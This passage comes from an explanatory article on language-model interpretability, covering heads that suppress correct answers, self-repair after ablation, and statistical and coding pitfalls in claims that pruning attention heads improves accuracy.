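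A typical prompt lists pairs of numbers with labels, such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B", and ends with an unlabelled pair, "6,3", for the model to label. The hidden rule here is that a sum above 7 means A. One family of rules compares the numbers with each other or with a threshold, and the other tests whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The examples are labelled correctly, unlike those that revealed the false induction heads described earlier.

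Wang chose the heads using one set of prompts, then ablated them on 500 new prompts per setting. The table gives accuracy in percent for three Pythia models.

| Rules and model | Intact | Cancellers zeroed | Cancellers averaged | Writers zeroed | Writers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 54.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Comparison, 1B | 57.6 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 41.6 | 43.0 |
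| Comparison, 1.4B | 60.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Replacing their outputs with averages changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points.

These gains may not mean that the models got better at working out the rule. If the numbers and rules were drawn evenly, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on the divisibility rules. The intact models did no better than that, so an ablation that just made them give the common label more often would raise accuracy. Averaging the writers' outputs raised accuracy in all three divisibility settings, even though those heads support the right answer, which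 suggests that something like this happened.

There is better evidence that the heads oppose the right answer. Wang identified them by changing the rule in the examples while keeping the question the same, and a constant bias towards one label can't explain an effect that depends on the rule. The two groups' effects can also offset each other. In the smallest model on the comparison rules, zeroing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25, zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and zeroing both left it unchanged.

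Whether the cancellers hurt or helped depended on the task. When Wang zeroed the cancellers found on the comparison rules in the smallest model, the right answer's logit fell by 1.56 on prompts that asked for antonyms but rose slightly on prompts about capital cities. Pruning these heads after testing only number rules or capitals would make the model worse at antonyms.

### Opposition without a target

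Opposition also extends far beyond a few specialized heads. Oskin found that the contributions lowering the predicted token's logit usually far exceed the net total and are spread thinly over a large part of each network. In his main model, which has the same design as GPT-2 small, it takes about half of the 46,080 components to account for 90% of the total push on the logit, counting both upward and downward pushes.

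He also looked for components that lower the score of a particular losing candidate. He took pairs of positions in ordinary text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, each a plausible alternative at the other position. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token received positive support overall but lost because the winner received more, by a median of three to five logits. Removing the eight components that did most to lower the loser made it win in only 8 to 26% of pairs, and Oskin reports that the same would happen for any token. Removing eight of the winner's supporters changed the prediction in 30 to 72% of pairs.

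Nearly every token receives large negative contributions, so a negative contribution is poor evidence that a component is correcting or causing a mistake. But Oskin compared winning and losing tokens, not right and wrong predictions, so this doesn't rule out components that specifically oppose right answers. The test could also easily miss a copy-suppressing head, because it removed only eight components and he counts a whole attention head as 64 separate channels.

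### Self-repair

Opposing components also affect what happens when a researcher removes something else. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later components must have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the total change in the logit minus the change in the head's own contribution:

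$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{contribution} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Researchers first noticed this in the name task, where other heads took over some of the copying when the name movers were missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a model with 7 billion weights completing factual statements. They expected that ablating a whole layer of attention heads would reduce the model's support for the answer by at least the layer's own contribution, because it might also disrupt later steps. In most layers, the reduction was smaller than that contribution.

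In the examples from McGrath and colleagues, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the top token's logit, now lowered it less. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads, though the repair was only partial on average.

These backups developed even though the model was trained without dropout, a common method that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network at each training step.

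Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they removed individual heads from several families of models on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit. A gain on a single prompt therefore doesn't show that the removed head opposed the right token.

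### Where the repair comes from

Part of the repair needs no reaction from any head or neuron. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalization divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no later component changes its output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{contribution}$$

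Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor can therefore produce almost all the repair in the example above.

This does little to protect the prediction, because the logits of competing tokens grow too. If the closest rival has a logit of 13, the right token leads by 2 before the ablation. Afterwards the logits are 14.79 and 13.26, so the lead is 1.53. The right token's logit fell by only 0.21, but its lead fell by 0.47, nearly the head's full contribution. Oskin therefore measures damage by the lead. In some models trained by others, the logit and the lead changed in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases.

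Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization made up for about 30% of a head's contribution on average across many layers, though they warn that this figure is rough. The effect was especially strong when they replaced a head's output with zeros, which can shorten the stream a lot.

Apparent repair can also occur when removing one component leaves a later one with nothing to oppose. Suppose one component adds 1 to a token's logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the first component, the second subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 of apparent repair comes from the second component no longer subtracting.

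Copy suppression works this way. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the resulting self-repair. Because the ablation reduced support for "Mary", the negative heads attended to her name less and so suppressed it less. Other heads, called backup name movers, attended to the name more and began to copy it.

Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that behave like the negative heads. In one test on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of a removed head's contribution on over 40% of the tokens studied. The neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, so the compensation doesn't seem to come from a fixed set of neurons.

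They also offer a more speculative explanation, that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, which each layer refines. If an early head fails to copy a name, a later head copies it. This fits the backup name movers, which also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. But later layers don't seem to make up for lost induction heads in this way, so the explanation can't apply to everything.

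### Standing counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair is a response already present in the intact model. They tested this by adjusting a component gradually instead of removing it. Another component that responds only when the signal is too weak should stay the same until the signal falls below some level, while one that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength should change steadily.

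Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set those neurons to different values on a scale they call the dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron keeps its normal activation, at $\lambda = -1$ it takes the activation it had on the opposite statement in the pair, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two.

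An ordinary zero ablation can change a neuron's activation by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 0 on the false one. Setting it to zero changes nothing on the false statement, but on the true statement it gives the model the same activation that normally signals "false".

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the right answer at each dose. They found that its contribution was close to a straight line:

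$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, if $\text{own}_r = -0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the unit lowers the right answer's lead by 1.5 in the intact model and by 0.5 when the signal is neutral, and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, though someone who saw only the first and last values might conclude that it had begun to compensate for the reversal.

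Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two held-out doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small fit the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual in these cases, but weaker evidence that every apparent backup already opposes the answer. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is neutral. It fits the equation and counts as a counterweight, but most people would also call it a backup. Some of the units Ahmad and colleagues examined were indeed inactive at the start.

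This experiment examined only units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. It also used only statement pairs that the model judged correctly. Removing a counterweight could therefore increase the right answer's lead, but the experiment couldn't show whether doing so corrects mistakes.

### What pruning can cost

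Self-repair can make a useful head look dispensable, much as duplication does in the earlier two-head example. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this could explain why Michel and colleagues were able to remove single heads with so little effect on performance, but nobody has tested this on the models Michel and colleagues used.

Opposing heads can also compensate for each other. In GPT-2 small, if the layer 10 head fails to suppress a word, the prediction of that word is still strong when it reaches the layer 11 head, which then suppresses it more. Removing one head therefore gives too low an estimate of the effect of removing both.

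Oskin found a more general sign of redundancy. For each prediction, he searched for a small set of components that could produce the token with everything else at that position switched off. He ran the search from two starting points, and in about a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no components in common. The model could evidently reach the same answer by more than one route. This suggests that deleting one route might change nothing and then deleting the other might do serious damage, but he didn't prune a model to find out. Remeasuring every remaining head after each deletion would guard against this, and Shapley scores partly account for it.

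To measure the effect of losing a suppressing head, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the main one in fully trained Pythia models with its average. The right name's lead fell by 1.6 to 2.7 logits. Accuracy on the name task, which had been close to 100%, fell to 78% in the smallest model and 90% in the next, but was still 99% in the largest, where other components evidently contributed more to the task.

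The evidence on overconfidence is narrower, because McDougall and colleagues measured it only for one head's direct contribution in GPT-2 small. Nobody seems to have checked whether overconfidence explains why loss sometimes rises when accuracy improves, as in some of the LASER results. A search that measures only accuracy would miss this rise in loss. For example, deleting a neuron that lowers all the logits together hardly changes the top answer, so the neuron would seem useless even if deleting it made the model's probabilities much less reliable.

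Losing a backup is the most speculative of these harms. Heads in a finished model don't fail at random, so removing a head that served only as a backup would do no harm unless someone later pruned the head it compensates for. The more immediate risk is that the backup head also has another function. The backup name movers contribute little on the name task but copy names in other text, so deleting them based on that task alone might make the model worse at ordinary prediction. None of these studies permanently removed the backup heads and measured the result on a broad range of text.

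## How to tell a real gain from chance or artefact

When Mishra removed three heads at random from a small reasoning model, one of the removals raised accuracy by 4.6 points. A search through hundreds of heads is far more likely to produce a gain like that by chance. Even a gain that isn't due to chance may come from a coding error, or from answers that are easier for the scoring program to parse.

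### The best of 576 useless removals

Suppose a model has 576 heads, and removing any one of them has no real effect on accuracy. Each removal still disturbs the model a little. It changes 4% of the answers between right and wrong, and each change is equally likely to go either way. On a discovery set of 2,000 questions, that makes 80 changed answers. On average the removal corrects 40 and breaks 40, but the split varies like the result of 80 coin tosses. If a fraction $q$ of $N$ answers changes, the standard error of the change in accuracy (the typical size of the chance error) is

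$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{2000}} \approx 0.0045$$

or about 0.45 points. Most removals therefore appear to change accuracy by less than half a point. But the highest of 576 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.1 standard errors above zero. The best head therefore appears to gain about 1.4 points, or 28 questions, although it does nothing.

Chance produces larger apparent gains when the discovery set is smaller. With 374 questions, removing the useless head that scores best by luck appears to gain about 3.2 points. Removing several heads together also inflates the apparent gain. If the effects of the three luckiest heads on the 2,000 questions added up, removing all three would appear to gain nearly 4 points.

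The example favours the removals in one respect. Dutta and colleagues point out that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but randomly changing a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one in three chance of making it right. Random disturbance should therefore lower accuracy on most multiple-choice tests.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping": using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. In its example, researchers record the activity of a group of neurons before and after a treatment and find no overall change. They then sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were probably quiet by chance in the first recording, so they would have become more active without any treatment.

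### What a held-out set corrects

When a useless head comes out on top in the search, it is because removing it happened to raise accuracy on the 2,000 questions in the discovery set. On new questions, the average gain from removing it is zero. The standard error on another 2,000 questions is still 0.45 points, but there is now only one head to test, so a gain of 1.4 points would be strong evidence of a real effect.

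If some heads really are detrimental, the gain from removing them shrinks on new questions but doesn't disappear. For example, if the heads' real effects vary as much as the chance errors do, removing the head that looks most harmful appears to gain about 2 points on the discovery set and gains about 1 point on the held-out set. The gain that Lin and colleagues measured with CLIP shrank in much the same way on new images.

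Even a held-out set can become less reliable if researchers repeatedly use it to choose between candidates. Someone who tries ten useless candidates on the held-out questions and reports the best will find a gain of about 0.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this in their three-head search by fixing the set of heads before measuring its gain.

### Counting corrected and broken answers

Two accuracy figures aren't enough to tell whether the difference between them is due to chance. Judging SmolLM3's gain of 8 questions out of 500 on MBPP would also require knowing how many answers the removal corrected and how many it broke.

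McNemar's test, a standard method for this situation, uses only the answers that changed. If the removal corrected $f$ answers and broke $b$, the gain is $(f-b)/N$. If the removal has no real effect, each of the $f+b$ changes is equally likely to be a correction or a break, which is how *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, states the assumption. When $f$ is larger than $b$, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

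$$p = 2\sum_{k=f}^{f+b}\binom{f+b}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{f+b}$$

With 8 corrections and no breaks, this is 2/256, twice the chance of getting eight heads in eight coin tosses. Every row below has a gain of 1.6 points.

| Corrected | Broken | Probability under chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.22 |
| 38 | 30 | 0.40 |

Unchanged answers don't affect the test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with only 20 problems, in which a new method corrects 8 answers and breaks 1. The nine changed answers are enough to give a p-value of 0.04.

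*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the difference with a confidence interval that accounts for this pairing. The approximate 95% interval for the first row of the table is a gain of 0.5 to 2.7 points. For the last row, it runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 4.8.

These probabilities apply only to a removal chosen in advance. If 576 useless removals each changed exactly eight answers, about two would correct all eight by chance. It would therefore be a mistake to run McNemar's test on the same results used to select the best removal, even if the resulting probability were small.

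A model that generates text partly at random adds a second source of chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the particular questions in a test, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Running the same test several times reveals only prediction noise, so three runs on the same 200 questions can give similar scores even if the model would score quite differently on another 200.

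Wang also shows that a better design can detect smaller differences. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models that solve about half of them must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant at the usual 0.05 level if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing may help more when comparing a model with its ablated copy, since they should be more alike than two separate models.

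### Code that removes the wrong thing

A held-out set can't correct an error in the experiment itself. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it didn't ablate them.

Each head in a layer produces a short list of numbers. The layer joins these lists end to end, multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the product to the residual stream. After the multiplication, every number can contain a contribution from every head. The program zeroed a head-sized block of numbers after the multiplication, when it should have done so before.

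Suppose a layer has two heads that each output one number, $a$ and $b$, and the projection turns these into $(a+b,\ a-b)$. The correct way to remove the first head is to set $a$ to zero before the projection, which gives $(b,\ -b)$. Zeroing the first number after the projection instead gives $(0,\ a-b)$, which still depends on both heads.

Huang measured the effect of all 144 heads with both versions of the code. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again didn't overlap. The faulty code ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking, so its output would not have revealed the mistake. Huang's corrected code includes a test that each ablation zeroes only one head's numbers. Nguyen and colleagues say they zeroed heads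 before the projection, which is the correct place.

### Accuracy at its floor and ceiling

Huang used two tasks. In the copying task, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. In the arithmetic task, it has to add two numbers between 1 and 20. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones.

Accuracy can't fall below zero, so checking for side effects with this arithmetic task would reveal none, however much damage the removal did. On the copying task, accuracy could rise by only half a point, so a search for detrimental heads would find almost nothing. A removal could also greatly lower the probability the model assigns to the right word without changing its top answer, which would leave accuracy the same.

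The log-probability of the right answer can still change in both cases. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, or a probability of about 44%, even though the model nearly always ranked the right word first. The LASER results showed that log-probability and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so log-probability is useful alongside accuracy but can't replace it.

### Comparing with other heads

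Huang then looked for heads that help with copying, using half of the 200 copying examples as a discovery set and the other half as a held-out set. Huang removed heads one at a time and picked the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word on the discovery set. On the held-out set, removing one of these five reduced the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third.

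Whether 0.412 is a large effect depends on what removing other heads does. Huang removed 1,000 random sets of five heads, and the average effect was 0.029. For another 1,000 sets, which excluded the chosen five heads but had the same number of heads from each layer, the average was 0.051. This layer-matched control is the stricter one here because four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where a removal can disturb every later layer. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412.

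The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, by about 0.27, so the difference between the two tasks was 0.139. About 8% of random sets had a difference at least that large. Huang had planned a single larger run with 500 examples per task, to be reported whatever the result. In that run, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the five chosen heads affected copying much more than arithmetic, and no random set matched them. Huang used only zero ablation and one division of the data, so other replacement values or divisions might give different results.

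For a detrimental head, the same comparison between tasks would help to decide between the weak and the strong hypothesis.

A study of detrimental heads would need a stricter control than Huang's, which averaged effects measured for each head separately and so doesn't show what happens when several heads are removed together. The study should also test as many random combinations of heads as the search tested, which is 175 for the three-head search.

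*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more general check, which is to run the whole method on something with no real effect, such as a network with random weights or data with shuffled labels. Its title refers to a brain-scanning demonstration in which a dead fish appeared to show brain activity. For a search like the three-head one, researchers could shuffle the right answers in the discovery set and search again. The gain reported on the shuffled answers would be a rough estimate of how much the search can find in noise.

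### Better answers or better formatting

In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that a model needs for mathematics. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, and selected weights that scored highly on GSM8K but not on a test of general language ability. Setting these weights to zero should make a model worse at mathematics, and it usually did.

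In Qwen3 4B, however, zeroing about 16,000 of them improved the model's GSM8K score. Shomali and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The strict score counts an answer only if it appears in the required form, "The answer is" followed by the number. The flexible score accepts a suitable number found elsewhere in the output. The table converts their relative changes into percentage accuracy for the two language tests they used to select the weights. RACE is a reading-comprehension test.

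| Language test used | Strict, intact | Strict, pruned | Flexible, intact | Flexible, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 73.5 | 87.7 | 81.5 | 85.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 70.7 |

In the first row, the strict score rose by 14 points but the flexible score by only 4. In the second row, the strict score rose by 6.5 points while the flexible score fell by 11. Someone who saw only the strict scores would conclude that both removals made the model better at mathematics.

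Shomali and colleagues read the outputs and found that the pruned model corrected some arithmetic. More often, it followed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, where the intact model had used its own. Its reasoning was also shorter, so it was less likely to reach the output limit, which was apparently 150 tokens in English. Even the 4-point gain under flexible scoring could partly come from finishing more answers within that limit.

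The flexible score is also an imperfect measure of mathematical ability. After pruning, it was lower than the strict score in both rows, so the program must sometimes have picked the wrong number from an output that stated the right answer. In German, the intact model scored 68.5% on the strict measure and 40.0% on the flexible one.

It is also unclear how stable the gain is. When Shomali and colleagues used RACE with a tighter threshold, which selects far fewer weights, the strict score fell by 22% instead of rising by 19%. They used three random seeds per setting but the same 200 questions throughout. The 19% gain was also the most striking among many combinations of model, language and threshold. The safest test is to allow enough tokens for every answer, score the outputs both ways, and read those where the scores disagree.

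### Losses that an average hides

Many of a model's answers can also change without changing its average accuracy. In the 145 comparisons where Singh found that a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, the median share of answers that had changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, compression corrected 34 answers and broke 34 on a test of 198 questions. McNemar's test correctly gives a p-value of 1, since there is no evidence that either model is more accurate. But a third of the results had changed, and someone who relied on the original model's answers would notice. Dutta and colleagues also judged models' performance on a task by hand and with GPT-4. Compressed models with many such changes did significantly worse than the originals, although their accuracy on standard benchmarks had barely changed.

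A steady average can hide serious losses on one kind of input. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) studied pruning-identified exemplars, which are inputs on which pruned and unpruned networks give different predictions. They used BERT and an older design called a BiLSTM, and trained 30 copies of each from different random starts. They then compared the most common prediction among the pruned copies with the most common among the unpruned copies.

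With 20% of BERT's weights removed, the two groups disagreed on 3 to 8% of examples in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, depending on the pruning method. With half the weights removed, they disagreed on 5 to 26%. Accuracy fell much more on these examples than on the whole test set.

That last result follows partly from the definition. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the two groups disagree on 50. The unpruned networks get 30 of those right and the pruned ones get 15. Overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, but on the 50 questions it falls from 60% to 30%. Any net loss occurs on questions where the predictions differ, so the drop in accuracy is always larger when measured on those questions alone.

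The properties of the texts are better evidence, because Tropeano and colleagues measured them independently of the predictions. On the same test, the affected texts were slightly longer and harder to read, with up to 6% more difficult words on average across the pruning methods. They were also more common among the training examples with the most influence on learning. But the paper measured influence as the distance between the network's probabilities and the right label, so these may just be the examples the network predicted worst.

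The differences in the texts are small, and Tropeano and colleagues pruned for compression and retrained the networks, so their figures may not apply to removing a few heads from a current model. Researchers can run a similar check on such a model without the circularity by dividing the questions by length, subject or language before looking at any results, then comparing accuracy within each group. A removal that raises accuracy by 4 points on 900 short questions and lowers it by 16 points on 100 long ones still gives an overall gain of 2 points.

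### What a convincing study would report

- The number of removals tried, the questions used to choose among them, and the gain on held-out questions used only once. Repeating the search with new discovery samples would show whether it finds the same components or similar gains.
- The number of answers corrected and broken, with a paired confidence interval.
- Results with zeros and with averages as replacement values, and a test that the code changes only the intended component.
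- The gain from applying the same search to random components, matched by layer.
- Strict and flexible scores, the share of outputs cut off by the length limit, and how often the model gives each possible answer before and after removal.
- Accuracy on other tasks and on groups of questions defined in advance, along with the loss on ordinary text.
- Calibration, which means how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time, and removal can disturb this even when accuracy improves.
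- A fine-tuned model that had the same labelled examples and the same amount of computation. If a training step costs about three times as much as an ordinary run, the 741 runs of the three-head search would pay for nearly 250 passes through the discovery questions. That is far more than fine-tuning normally needs, so the comparison should also include a cheaper fine-tuned model, stopped when its accuracy on separate validation questions no longer improves.
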